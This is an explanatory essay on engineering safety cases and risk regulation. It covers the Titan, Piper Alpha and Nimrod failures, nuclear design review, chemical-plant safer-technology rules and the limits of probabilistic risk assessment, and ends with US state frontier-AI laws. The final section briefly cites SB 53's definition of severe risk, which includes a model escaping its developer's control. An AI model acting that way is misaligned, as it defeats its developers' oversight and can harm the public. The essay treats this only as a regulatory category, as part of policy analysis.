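US Coast Guard investigators reported in August 2025 that no government or recognised organisation had registered, certified or inspected the Titan submersible (The Maritime Executive, *USCG Report on Titan Cites Glaring Failures Calling Incident Preventable*). They thought the failure began either in the front of the carbon-fibre hull or in the glue that joined it to a titanium dome. DW reported that in October the NTSB found that the hull contained multiple anomalies and had never been strong or durable enough. The NTSB blamed OceanGate's inadequate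 engineering process. According to gCaptain, it also considered voluntary guidance and the US rules for small passenger vessels insufficient for such craft.

In a 2019 blog post, OceanGate defended its decision not to have the Titan independently checked, arguing that outside reviewers would slow innovation and that operator error causes most marine accidents. In effect, the company proposed careful operation as a substitute for independent review of the hull. It also relied on sensors to warn the pilot if the hull was failing. After a loud bang at the end of a dive in July 2022, the sensors recorded a lasting change in how the hull strained under pressure, but OceanGate misread the data and kept diving.

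### What a safety case contains

A rule requiring a safety case would have made OceanGate explain in writing why the hull would survive, and persuade someone with the power to refuse. For the coastal nuclear plant with the 6-metre sea wall, part of a safety case might look like this:

- Claim: no flood will stop the reactor's cooling.
- Argument: the wall keeps the sea away from the generators and the pumps remove rain and spray, so the cooling always has power.
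- Evidence: structural calculations for the wall, pump tests and tide records.
- Assumption: the sea will never rise more than 6 metres at this site.

An assessor can reject the evidence, the argument or the assumption. The evidence is weak if the tide records cover only 40 years. The argument fails if the spare pump would flood along with the first. A geologist's report of sand far inland undermines the assumption, and the assessor can then refuse the whole case even if every calculation is correct. The format helps because the company has to write down the number six and defend it. It helps much less with an assumption so familiar that nobody thinks to state it.

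*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), a paper mainly about AI, stresses that engineers in established industries start a safety case when they start the design and keep revising it until they scrap the system. An aircraft engine is safe because of decisions engineers make throughout its development, and testing the finished engine supplies only part of the evidence. If a company writes the case after finishing the design, it can usually change only the argument and not the design.

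### From British reactors to the North Sea

Feakins and colleagues date the formal safety case to Britain's nuclear industry in 1965. British nuclear inspectors set general goals and expect the operator to show how its plant meets them, whereas US regulators set detailed limits, such as a maximum temperature of 2,200 degrees for fuel tubes. A British operator needs the regulator's agreement before important steps, such as starting a reactor.

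The approach spread offshore after the disaster on Piper Alpha, a North Sea oil platform that its operator, Occidental, had converted to process gas as well. On 6 July 1988 the night crew started a pump without knowing that the day shift had removed its safety valve. Gas leaked and exploded. The walls between the platform's sections could resist an oil fire but not an explosion, so the blast broke through them and wrecked the control room. About 20 minutes later the fire burst a gas pipeline from a neighbouring platform. The disaster killed 167 people, many of whom had waited in the accommodation block for helicopters that could not land in the smoke.

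The missing valve was a procedural failure, but the design was also at fault because Occidental had added gas without reconsidering what the walls had to withstand. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, reported in 1990 that government inspections of the platform had been too superficial to test its safety. An inspector had visited less than two weeks before the disaster.

Cullen recommended that each operator submit a safety case, and that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) take over from the energy department, which also promoted oil production. From November 1995, no platform in British waters could operate without a case that HSE had accepted. The operator had to analyse the fires and explosions that could occur on its platform. To address what had gone wrong in the accommodation block, it also had to show that the crew would have a refuge that could survive them long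 enough for an evacuation.

No British platform has had a comparable accident since. It is hard to tell how much safety cases contributed, because a conventional 1989 rule had already required emergency valves on the pipelines feeding each platform.

British operators must also reduce risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable", which means making any improvement unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. This is stricter than the NRC's comparison of costs and benefits. For nuclear risks to the public, HSE's guidance has suggested that a company may have to spend up to about 2 times the benefit where the risk is low and 10 times where it is high. The higher sea wall discussed earlier would cost $20 million and prevent an estimated $3 million of damage, so its cost is about 6.7 times its benefit. It fails the American test, but in Britain the company would have to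 build it if the risk counted as high. The British test depends on the flood estimate, as the NRC's does.

### The Nimrod Review

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a surveillance aircraft designed in the 1960s, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in mid-air. All 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably leaked onto a very hot air pipe in a compartment with no fire protection.

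The Nimrod's manufacturer, BAE Systems, prepared a safety case for the aircraft for the Ministry of Defence between 2001 and 2005. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the government's review of the accident, called it a "lamentable job from start to finish" in his 2009 report. The people involved had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years, so they treated the work as form-filling. BAE handed the safety case over with about 40 per cent of the hazards still open and another 30 per cent unclassified. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, supported it without reading BAE's reports properly.

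The case rated a fuel leak in the compartment as improbable, meaning it might happen to one or two aircraft in the life of the fleet. The air force's fault records showed an average of about 40 fuel leaks a year across the fleet. That average covers leaks anywhere on the aircraft, but it should have prompted someone to ask where the rating came from. Haddon-Cave concluded that a competent safety case would have identified the danger and prevented the accident.

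Engineers call this kind of document "paper safety". Haddon-Cave wanted to keep the method but make it shorter and rename it a "risk case", so that its writers would start from the dangers. The Ministry of Defence considered and rejected risk cases, according to Feakins and colleagues.

### Leveson's criticism and the replies

In a 2011 paper, Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued that the problem with the Nimrod's safety case comes from the method itself. People asked to show that a system is safe look for evidence that it is and tend to overlook or explain away evidence that it isn't, which psychologists call confirmation bias. Leveson proposed that engineers instead try to show that the system is unsafe and then fix what they find. She also noted that almost nobody had measured whether safety cases reduce accidents.

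Defenders usually reply that a good safety case contains the search Leveson wants, because its writers list the hazards before arguing about each one, and that a case without this work is a bad case. This is true, but an assessor who sees only the finished argument may not be able to tell how thoroughly the writers searched for hazards.

Other researchers, including John Goodenough and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University, have proposed building the argument by listing reasons a claim could be wrong and trying to eliminate each one with evidence. For the coastal plant, reasons to doubt the 6-metre figure could include short tide records, an unmapped fault offshore, or a wall that has sunk since it was built. If the evidence eliminated two of the three, readers would see which doubt remained. Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby have similarly asked the people writing the argument to record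 the objections they considered and how they answered them. Both ideas make it harder to leave out bad news, though neither helps with a doubt that nobody thinks of.

Confirmation bias also affects companies that never write a safety case. Boeing's staff worked under detailed rules and hazard classes but still gave too little weight to a test pilot who took more than 10 seconds to react. A company that writes a safety case will always want it to succeed, so much depends on the assessor, and on the Nimrod the assessor failed too.

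### Generic design assessment

Since 2007, Britain's nuclear regulators have offered reactor companies a generic design assessment, in which they review a design before anyone applies to build it at a particular site. The Office for Nuclear Regulation examines safety and security, and the environmental regulators examine waste and discharges. If they find a problem at this stage, the company can still change the design. The assessment is voluntary, and a company whose design passes still needs a site licence.

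The first completed assessment was of the EPR, a French design. In 2009 inspectors rejected the premise that two of its layers of protection were independent. They objected that the computers protecting the reactor were too closely connected to the computers running it, so one fault might disable both. The French and Finnish regulators then joined them in a public statement. In response, the developers, EDF and Areva, added a backup system that uses no computers, and the ONR accepted the design in December 2012.

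Flood estimates get less attention at this stage. Because there is no site yet, the company assumes a range of floods, earthquakes and temperatures and shows that the design can cope with them. No one checks whether the sea at a real location stays within that range until site licensing.

The review can be slow and expensive. Westinghouse's AP1000 design received interim approval in December 2011 with 51 issues unresolved. The company paused work on them for several years and got full approval in 2017, but nobody has built an AP1000 in Britain. In 2024, while explaining its own delays and overspending at Hinkley Point, EDF said that British regulations had required 7,000 substantial changes to the EPR it is building there, which needed 35 per cent more steel and 25 per cent more concrete. Even so, the figures illustrate how much a design can change when a regulator does not accept another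 country's approval as sufficient.

### Deciding whether a practice is justified

Britain also allows a new class of practice involving radiation only if a government minister decides that its economic, social or other benefits outweigh the harm it may do to health. This decision, required under regulations from 2004, is separate from the ONR's assessment. In 2010 the energy secretary decided that the EPR and the AP1000 were justified because they would provide secure, low-carbon electricity and the expected harm from radiation was small. Parliament approved both decisions.

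This question is more basic than any the regulators ask about pumps or walls, and some practices fail it. For example, the law bans adding radioactive material to toys and cosmetics, however carefully a manufacturer does it. But the minister who decided whether reactors were justified was also responsible for a policy of building them, much as the MMS both leased the seabed and policed it. The estimate of harm also depends on the accident calculations, so a justification decision is unsound if the engineering behind those calculations is unsound.

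The minister does not have to find the best way of making electricity. The International Commission on Radiological Protection, which developed the justification principle, says that finding the best alternative is normally beyond the responsibility of radiation authorities. A reactor can therefore be justified even if another technology would do less harm.

### Safer alternatives in New Jersey

Some rules for chemical plants do ask about alternatives. Trevor Kletz, a safety adviser at the British company ICI, summed up the reasoning in the 1970s: what you don't have can't leak. In a proposed rule, EPA's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026), the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sorts safety measures into four kinds, which the coastal plant can illustrate:

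| Kind of measure | How it works | At the coastal plant |
|---|---|---|
| Inherently safer | Removes or reduces the hazard | Building on the bluff |
| Passive | Works without people or power | The sea wall |
| Active | Needs power or moving parts | The pumps |
| Procedural | Needs people to act | Closing the gates before a storm |

Since 2008 New Jersey has required every plant that holds large amounts of the most dangerous chemicals to review whether it could use inherently safer technology, report its findings and update the review at least every five years. The plant must say whether each alternative is feasible but doesn't have to adopt it. The campaign group PEER considered this a major weakness and noted that the chemical industry praised the rules while unions condemned them.

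New Jersey's Department of Environmental Protection has published results for two periods. Its *Inherently Safer Technology (IST) Implementation Summary* (2010) reports that 41 of 85 plants made or scheduled 143 changes in the first period. Two water treatment plants removed the risk of a poisonous cloud by replacing chlorine gas with sodium hypochlorite, which is essentially bleach. The department's *Inherently Safer Technology (IST) Implementation Summary/Update* (2022) covers 2016 to mid-2021, when 37 of 91 plants reported 118 changes, but no plant completely eliminated a listed chemical as a direct result of its review.

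Many of the changes were useful but not inherently safer, because they did not reduce the hazard itself. Examples from the lists are leak detectors, warning labels, a foam system for fires and closed-circuit television.

Most plants in the later period were on at least their second review, and many said they had already made the feasible changes. That is plausible, and the effect of state pollution planning laws similarly faded after about six years. But plants also rejected large changes because of their cost. One refinery reported in the first round that replacing hydrogen fluoride, a very toxic acid used to make high-octane petrol, would be too expensive.

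### Contra Costa County and the Chevron fire

Contra Costa County, near San Francisco, has required its refineries and chemical plants to consider inherently safer systems since 1999, after a series of accidents. Its rules go further than New Jersey's. *Process Hazard Analysis/Action Items* (Contra Costa Health Services, 2011) states that plants should reduce hazards to the greatest extent feasible. According to Contra Costa Health, a 2000 amendment requires a plant to document why a safer system is impractical. A document from the department shows that it later proposed wording under which higher costs or lower profits alone would not be enough to justify that conclusion. County engineers review each plant's safety plan, audit the plant at least every three years and make their findings public.

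The city of Richmond adopted the same requirements for Chevron's refinery in 2001. On 6 August 2012, a badly corroded pipe at the refinery burst and caught fire, which endangered 19 workers and led more than 15,000 residents to seek medical attention, according to ISHN's *CSB wants big changes in Calif. refinery regulations* (2014). The US Chemical Safety Board (CSB), which investigates such accidents, found that Chevron had repeatedly failed over ten years to apply inherently safer design and upgrade the pipes (CSB's *In Wake of Chevron 2012 Pipe Rupture and Fire in Bay Area*). A steel with more chromium would have resisted the corrosion, but the local rule, though it addressed the right question, failed for ten years to get the pipe replaced.

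The CSB's staff proposed that California adopt safety cases for refineries, with inspectors as well trained as the companies' engineers. Two of the board's three members voted in January 2014 to delay the proposal, and in its final report that November the board asked the state to strengthen its existing rules. Contra Costa amended its ordinance in June 2014 to require a fuller analysis of safer systems, according to the CSB's *Status Change Summary* (2018).

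The county believes its programme works. Contra Costa Health Services reported in its *Industrial Safety Ordinance Annual Performance Review and Evaluation Report* (2022) that major accidents had become less severe since the ordinance began, with minor exceptions. But the programme covers only six plants, so one bad year can reverse the trend. In November 2022 the Martinez refinery released about 20 tons of dust containing metals over the surrounding town, and a fire there in February 2025 burned for days.

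The same report shows how loosely plants use the term "inherently safer." The Phillips 66 refinery counted 14 changes as inherently safer in 2020–21 but classified only four of them as inherent. Two of those four substituted chemicals and two removed equipment. The Martinez refinery's list included ten changes to written procedures.

### The EPA's 2024 rule

In March 2024 the EPA went further than both programmes by requiring some plants to act on their findings. All refineries and chemical makers in the highest tier of its accident programme would have to analyse safer alternatives. A group of 662 facilities would also have to assess whether inherently safer changes were practicable and adopt at least one passive measure or something equally protective. These were refineries using hydrogen fluoride, plants within a mile of another refinery or chemical plant, and plants with a recent accident.

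Existing plants have until 10 May 2027 to comply, but they may never have to. The EPA first required an analysis of alternatives in 2017 but withdrew the requirement in 2019, before it took effect. In February 2026 it proposed to drop the 2024 requirements for existing plants and have companies analyse alternatives only for new processes. This would relieve about 1,500 plants of the requirements, according to E&E News' *EPA targets Biden-era chemical accident prevention regs*. The change was still a proposal in July. Sidley's *Environmental, Health, and Safety Update* (2026) predicts lawsuits over the final version, as there were over each earlier rule.

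The EPA's main argument concerns cost. Accidents at the 662 facilities did an average of $277.6 million of damage a year from 2014 to 2023. Analysing alternatives and adopting measures would cost those facilities about $208.9 million a year. To break even, the rule would have to prevent

208.9 ÷ 277.6 = 0.75

or three-quarters of the damage, and the EPA knows of no data suggesting it could prevent even half.

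The calculation depends on a ten-year average that leaves out some kinds of harm and includes no catastrophe on the scale of Bhopal, where a gas leak from a pesticide plant killed thousands of people in 1984. If a release on that scale cost $10 billion and happened once in 50 years, it would add $200 million to the yearly average, and the rule would break even by preventing 44 per cent of the damage. The agency's figures can include damage from accidents that happened, but not from those that nearly did. In February 2015, for example, an explosion at a refinery in Torrance, California, nearly caused a release of hydrogen fluoride when it threw a piece of equipment weighing about 40 tons to within a few feet of a tank containing the chemical.

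The EPA also says that reportable accidents at all the plants in its programme fell from 147 in 2014 to 81 in 2023. SEJ's *Chemical Accidents Rise as Trump Admin Proposes Weakening Safety Rules* (2026) cites a nearly 50 per cent rise in recent years in releases that injured or killed people. Both could be right, because the total can fall while harmful releases increase.

The local programmes don't provide enough evidence to tell whether such rules prevent accidents. New Jersey had only zero to two accidents a year in the relevant industries. If it averaged one a year and its rule halved that, it would have about five in a decade instead of ten. Without the rule, it would still have five or fewer by chance in about 7 per cent of decades, so the effect of even a very successful rule would be hard to detect.

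### Industry's objection about shifting risks

Companies have long objected that a safer alternative can move a risk instead of removing it, and the EPA now accepts much of this argument. A new chemical or a redesigned process can bring hazards that the staff don't know how to handle. Food plants in New Jersey considered replacing the ammonia in their refrigerators with carbon dioxide, but carbon dioxide works at higher pressure and can suffocate people. Other refrigerants would have added to global warming. A refinery that switches from hydrogen fluoride to sulphuric acid no longer risks releasing a drifting toxic cloud of hydrogen fluoride, but it needs far more acid, which usually means more deliveries by road or rail.

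These are good reasons to compare whole systems, including transport and the people who would run the new process. They are weaker reasons to drop the analysis, because a company can find a shifted risk only by looking for it. The objection is stronger against requiring companies to adopt a measure, because a plant under a deadline might choose the cheapest one that qualifies. The 2024 rule reduced that danger by letting companies combine other measures instead of replacing the chemical, but a refinery could therefore comply and keep its hydrogen fluoride.

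The EPA's decision to keep the analysis for new processes makes engineering sense, because changing a design on paper costs far less than the $50 million to $900 million the agency estimates for converting or replacing a hydrogen fluoride unit. But the proposal would leave the choice at existing plants to their owners unless the agency took enforcement action. The EPA concludes that most owners manage the risk well because 6 of the 43 refineries with these units accounted for 89 per cent of the group's accident costs over the decade. The Torrance explosion is a reason for caution about that conclusion, since it could have become a far larger disaster if the debris had landed a few feet away.

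## How far tests and calculations can confirm a safety premise

New Jersey's chemical plants have so few accidents that nobody can tell whether the state's safety rule prevents any. The same lack of evidence limits even a regulator that wants to test a safety premise and has the engineers to do it. Some premises are easy to check. An inspector can test a sample of steel, and a few years of records will show how often a pump fails to start. But the safety case for a reactor or an airliner also depends on claims that certain events almost never happen, which are much harder to confirm.

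### What a failure-free test shows

Suppose a part fails at random, at a constant rate of λ failures an hour. The chance that it runs for T hours without failing is

e^(−λT)

This is about 5 per cent when λT equals 3. So if a part has run for T hours without a failure, engineers can say with 95 per cent confidence that its failure rate is below about 3/T. (For 99 per cent confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.)

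Testing can confirm modest reliability claims. A pump that runs for 3,000 hours without failing probably fails less than once in 1,000 hours. But the limit for a catastrophic failure on an airliner is one in a billion flight hours. Confirming that would take 3 billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years for a single unit.

Testing many copies at once can still take too long to confirm a very low failure rate. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli of NASA considered a flight computer that is allowed to fail once in a billion ten-hour flights. If 10,000 of these computers ran side by side, the first failure would take an average of 114 years to appear.

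Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, note that a system that just meets the limit still has about a 10 per cent chance of failing catastrophically at least once in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and that an airliner has many such systems. The limit is therefore not absurdly strict. The paper also shows that a failure-free test proves little without other evidence. Someone who knows only that a program has run for 1,000 hours without failing should give it an even chance of running for another 1,000 without failing.

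Finding and fixing faults brings diminishing returns, because the faults that cause the most failures tend to appear first. In one set of test data that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, the software's total running time at the 40th failure was 22 times the expected time to the next failure. By the 130th failure, it was 70 times. They also cite a study of large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

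Faster computers have made it possible to test software for much longer by simulating its surroundings. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accept that this is an improvement, but point out that engineers then have to trust the simulator and the program that checks the software's output.

Mathematical proof avoids the wait. Programmers can prove that software matches its specification, and computers can check such proofs line by line. But a proof applies only to a written description of a system and its surroundings. If the description of the coastal plant assumes that the sea never rises above 6 metres, a correct proof that the pump controls work does not cover a 14-metre wave.

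### The claim of one accident in a million reactor-years

*Empires built on sand* (Downer and Ramana, 2020) reports that safety assessments now commonly claim more than a million reactor-years between catastrophic failures, where a reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year. The French manufacturer Areva told a British regulator that its EPR would suffer core damage about once in 1.6 million years.

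By the 3/T rule, confirming a rate of one catastrophe per million reactor-years would take 3 million reactor-years without one. In January 2026 the IAEA put the world's total operating experience at 20,551 reactor-years, which is 0.7 per cent of that. With 415 reactors running, accumulating the rest would take about 7,200 years.

Five reactor cores have melted at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, or about one for every 4,100 years of reactor operation. If each reactor had had a one-in-a-million chance of a meltdown each year, the chance of at least one meltdown by now would have been about 2 per cent.

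This does not refute Areva's figure, which is for the EPR, a newer design with more safety equipment. But direct experience can't support the figure either, because very few EPRs have run, and none for long.

### How probabilistic risk assessment fills the gap

Engineers can't observe such rare accidents often enough to measure their frequency, so they calculate it from more common events that they can measure. In a probabilistic risk assessment, they list the events that could start an accident, such as a broken pipe or a power cut. For each one, they draw an event tree, which branches on whether each safety system works. They then use a fault tree to break each system down into the valves, switches and human actions that could make it fail. They multiply the frequency of the starting event by the probabilities along a branch to get the frequency of that accident, and add up the branches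 that end in a damaged core to get the total frequency of core damage.

Norman Rasmussen, an engineering professor at MIT, led the first large study of this kind for the AEC. Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review* (2023), a review of a history by the NRC's historian Thomas Wellock, says a plant had about 20,000 safety components and the study took 60 person-years. In January 1974 the AEC's chair told Congress that the odds of a significant meltdown were less than one in a million. The final report, in 1975, estimated the chance of a core melting at about one in 20,000 per reactor-year, and gave much smaller figures for accidents that would kill many people.

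The invented coastal plant shows how such a calculation works. Suppose it loses grid power once in 20 years. Two diesel generators should then start, and each fails to do so 1 time in 100. If neither starts, the crew has a few hours to restore power by other means, and fails 1 time in 10. If the generators fail independently, the yearly chance of core damage is

1/20 × 1/100 × 1/100 × 1/10 = 1 in 2,000,000

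The first three numbers could come from ordinary records, so the calculation doesn't require waiting 2 million years. But the result depends heavily on assumptions that are much harder to check. Each row of this table keeps the changes from the rows above it.

| Assumption | Yearly chance of core damage |
|---|---|
| The generators fail independently | 1 in 2,000,000 |
| One generator failure in 20 has a cause that disables both | 1 in 340,000 |
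| The crew fails half the time | 1 in 68,000 |
| Once in 1,000 years, a flood missing from the list destroys all the power supplies and defeats the crew | About 1 in 1,000 |

The second row describes a common-cause failure, in which one event disables several backups at once. Two generators may run on the same bad fuel, be serviced by a mechanic who makes the same mistake on both, or stand in the same basement. If 1 failure in 20 has a shared cause, both generators fail together about 1 time in 1,700 instead of 1 in 10,000. A third identical generator would then help little. It would cut the chance of losing every generator to one in a million if all failures were independent, but only to about 1 in 2,000 if the shared cause disables all three.

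Engineers cannot easily rule out a shared cause of failure by testing. Butler and Finelli imagine several versions of a program that each fail once in 100,000 hours. If the versions are independent, any two should fail together about once in 10 billion hours. If they actually fail together once in 10 million hours, engineers could run them for 100 years, most likely see no joint failure, and conclude that the system was about 1,000 times more reliable than it was.

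For less reliable software, researchers have directly tested whether separately written programs fail independently. John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 versions of the same program written separately and ran each on a million inputs. The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have by chance. Other researchers disputed details of the experiment, but later experiments reached the same conclusion. One explanation is that some problems are hard for everyone, so programmers working separately are likely to get the same cases wrong.

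The estimated chance that the crew will respond successfully is even more uncertain. In June 1985, a feedwater pump stopped at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. Twelve pieces of equipment malfunctioned over the next 20 minutes, some from common causes, and operators could not restart the feedwater from the control room. Two of them ran to locked rooms in the basement. The slower one threw the keys to the faster one, who undid the padlocks and reset the valves by hand. An analyst has to estimate the chance that such a recovery will work, but no plant has had enough similar emergencies to provide the data.

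An analyst can also leave an accident off the list. In 1975, electricians at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama were using a candle to look for air leaks and set fire to foam in a room full of control cables for two reactors. An analyst would not have needed to predict the candle, only to consider a fire in the room where the cables came together. The flood in the table's last row contributes 68 times as much to the result as everything else in the calculation. Its assumed frequency of once in 1,000 years is not an extreme guess, given the tsunami of 869 near Fukushima.

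Many experts rejected Rasmussen's totals at the time. Downer (2013), in *Disowning Fukushima*, recounts that Brookhaven National Laboratory, which had worked on earlier reactor studies, thought it would be "charlatanism" to predict such probabilities from so little data. An NRC-sponsored review group reported in 1978 that the new studies did not emphasise their uncertainties enough and that people were misusing them to judge whether reactor risks were acceptable. The NRC then conceded that the overall figure was unreliable but kept the method.

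### Downer's argument about airliners and reactors

Airliners seem to contradict this. Manufacturers reach their one-in-a-billion figures by the same kind of tests and multiplication, and decades of service have mostly proved those figures right. Downer (2017) offers an explanation in *The Aviation Paradox*.

No test reproduces the world exactly, and engineers have no rigorous way to show that a test includes everything that matters. To find out whether an aircraft engine can survive bird strikes, for example, they fire freshly killed birds into it from a cannon, but specialists still argue about which birds to use, how many and how fast. Small inaccuracies in a test rarely matter in engineering, because a bridge with a generous safety margin will stand anyway, but they matter a great deal when someone claims that a failure will happen only once in a billion hours.

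Downer concludes that aviation regulators actually judge an airliner's reliability by how often earlier airliners failed over millions of flights, rather than by tests. They check that the new airliner differs only slightly and expect it to perform about as well. Manufacturers keep to the same basic design for decades, and they waited until military aircraft had used electronic flight controls and composite materials for many years before putting them in airliners.

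They also learn from crashes. Pressure tests of the Comet, an early jet airliner, failed to reveal that stress fractures would form at the corners of its windows. Airliners have had rounded windows since two Comets were lost in the 1950s. Downer (2010), in *Anatomy of a Disaster*, uses the example of a Boeing 737 that lost an 18-foot strip of its fuselage over Hawaii in 1988, killing a flight attendant. Its designers had divided the metal skin into 10-inch panels so that a crack would open one small flap and release the pressure safely. Downer calls such events "epistemic accidents", meaning accidents caused by a well-founded engineering belief that turns out to be false.

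Downer uses Concorde to show what happens without a stable design. The supersonic airliner needed new wings, materials and landing gear, and it crashed once in about 50,000 flights, a far worse rate than ordinary airliners have. This is weaker evidence than Downer suggests, because by the same kind of statistics as before, a single crash in 50,000 flights is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about one in 9,000 to one in 2 million. The 737 MAX is a better example, since the older 737's good record did not cover the MAX's new software.

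Reactors have neither advantage. There are only a few hundred, their designs vary widely, and builders adapt even similar ones to the local risk of floods and earthquakes. The industry also grew faster than it gained experience. An essay on the same history, *Book Review*, notes that 25 years after the Wright brothers' first flight, a leading commercial aircraft was a biplane that carried up to four passengers. Twenty-five years after the first nuclear chain reaction, the United States had about eight commercial reactors running and 23 more under construction.

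After Chernobyl and Fukushima, nuclear experts stressed how different those reactors were from others. Downer replies that if an accident at one design is not evidence about another design, then neither are years without an accident. A nuclear regulator therefore has to predict extreme reliability from tests and models, which an aviation regulator only appears to do.

Downer concludes that nobody can objectively know the probability of a meltdown, and that reactors are probably less reliable than official assessments claim. Governments should therefore study the consequences of a severe accident as well as its likelihood, and reconsider evacuation plans, the clustering of reactors on one site, and perhaps nuclear power itself. *Rational Accidents* (Downer, 2024) extends the argument to other technologies that society can't allow to fail, such as deep-sea drilling platforms.

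The first half of that conclusion follows from the statistics. The second is less certain, because licensing calculations also use deliberately pessimistic assumptions, as the Idaho pipe-break tests showed. But pessimistic assumptions about a broken pipe don't compensate for leaving another accident off the list of those analyzed, and the number of core meltdowns so far supports Downer.

Downer and Ramana also exaggerate how much regulators rely on these figures when they say that assessments categorically dismiss accidents on the scale of Fukushima. The NRC's 1980 rule on evacuation plans and its 2012 order on long power cuts both apply regardless of a plant's calculated risk. The criticism applies better to rules that base protection on calculated risk, as the NRC's newer approach to emergency zones partly does.

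### Replies to the argument

Defenders of risk assessment often say that its main use is finding weak points, which it can do even if its estimate of the total risk is wrong, and they are largely right. Rasmussen's study found that small leaks, lesser disturbances and human error contributed more to the risk than the huge pipe break on which regulators had concentrated. The accident at Three Mile Island four years later supported this finding. In the invented plant, the calculation shows that a third identical generator is a poor investment across a wide range of failure rates.

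Astral Codex Ten also cites research showing that the rate of nuclear "events", most of them minor, fell to less than a quarter of its earlier level after Three Mile Island and Chernobyl. Risk assessment probably contributed to the decline, but so did the NRC's other reforms after Three Mile Island.

The reply doesn't help anyone who needs the total itself. The NRC would need reliable frequencies to drop "non-credible" accidents under its July 2026 proposal, and a list of weak points can't provide them. The list also leaves out any hazard the analyst didn't think of, so an engineer who left out the flood would spend the money on generators instead of flood protection.

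Another reply is that operating experience accumulates. Components start and stop thousands of times, so engineers know their failure rates fairly well. Minor incidents often reveal the conditions that can lead to serious accidents, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Key Reactor Accidents, Incidents, and Anomalies*. The 20,551 reactor-years accumulated so far are enough to test a claim of one accident in several thousand reactor-years. They also cast some doubt on Rasmussen's estimate of one in 20,000, which would imply about one melted core by now instead of the actual five, although that study modelled only two American plants.

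Bishop argues that engineers can claim more safety for software than testing alone would support, because operators correct faults as they appear and other equipment can prevent a failure from causing an accident. This argument suits a fleet of airliners, where a fault on one aircraft may cause a harmless warning and lead to a repair on all the others. It is less reassuring if the first serious failure could make a region uninhabitable. Operating experience with a new reactor design also accumulates very slowly. If a company builds ten and runs them for 60 years without a severe accident, the upper bound from the 3/T rule will still be about one severe accident per 200 reactor-years.

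The most convincing reply is that defence in depth doesn't require exact figures. A regulator can reject claims of very small failure probabilities and require another layer of protection instead. Littlewood and Strigini cite British nuclear guidance from 1991 under which nobody could claim that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands. A company can test software to that limit with about 30,000 realistic trials without a failure. If the plant needs more protection, the company has to add a different system.

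In 2011 Littlewood and Strigini reported that the protection system of the EPR proposed for Britain was required to fail no more than once in a billion demands, a standard 100 times stricter than the one for Sizewell B two decades earlier. Multiplying the failure probabilities of separate layers of protection can produce such a figure, but only by assuming that the layers fail independently, which no feasible test can confirm.

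Inspectors can still look for specific reasons why the layers might fail together, as British inspectors did when they found the EPR's computers too closely connected. They can ask whether two generators share a fuel tank, a manufacturer or a floor level. At the coastal plant, moving one generator to the bluff would cut the flood's contribution to the risk by a factor of about 100, if its cables and the pumps it powers also stay dry. That factor is the same whether such a flood comes every 500 years or every 5,000.

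## What AI laws require governments to examine

No US law requires officials to look for hidden weaknesses in an advanced AI model, as British inspectors did with the EPR's computers. Three states have passed laws on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems. All three require the developer to write its own safety rules, publish them and follow them. European Union officials can test a model themselves, and some proposals in the US Congress would let the government stop a model.

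### California and New York

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a frontier AI framework describing how they will assess and limit severe risks from their most capable models. A developer counts as large if it had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year and has trained a model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. A severe risk is one where a model could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident by giving expert help with a biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without human supervision, or escaping its developer's control.

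The law lists ten topics for the framework, including the thresholds at which the developer treats a model as potentially catastrophic, the safeguards it then applies, and its use of outside evaluators. The developer decides what to write under each heading.

Suppose a developer promises in its framework to add safeguards once a model answers 80 per cent of a set of expert virology questions correctly. The engineering premise is that a model scoring 79 can't give much help to someone trying to make a biological weapon. If the model scores 85 and the developer skips the safeguards, the developer breaks the law, and the state attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million. But the developer hasn't broken the law by setting the threshold at 80 if the safe figure was really 60. Like the 6-metre flood estimate, the threshold is a technical judgement that the safety plan depends on, and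 no official has to approve it.

Developers publish the framework on their websites, along with a report on each new model that summarises its risk assessments. They send California's Office of Emergency Services only summaries of the risks from models they use internally, normally every three months, and reports of critical safety incidents, which are due within 15 days. The office must review the incident reports but need not review the summaries, and the law gives it no power to reject a developer's technical judgement.

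A bad premise could still come to light in other ways. The law bars developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. It also protects employees who work on these risks if they report a specific and substantial danger to the public, even when the company has followed its framework. An engineer who thinks the 80 per cent figure is dangerously wrong could report it to the attorney general. But the law doesn't require anyone to report such concerns, and at Boeing at least four authorised reviewers knew about the 10-second pilot reaction and didn't tell the FAA.

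The final text of New York's RAISE Act, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, imposes nearly the same duties from 1 January 2027. It shortens the deadline for reporting incidents to 72 hours and creates an office in the Department of Financial Services to run the scheme. The office may consider a rule requiring developers to send it their frameworks, which implies that they don't otherwise have to. Large developers must file a disclosure statement to operate a frontier model in New York, but the law lists its contents as names, owners, addresses and contacts, none of which shows whether the model is safe.

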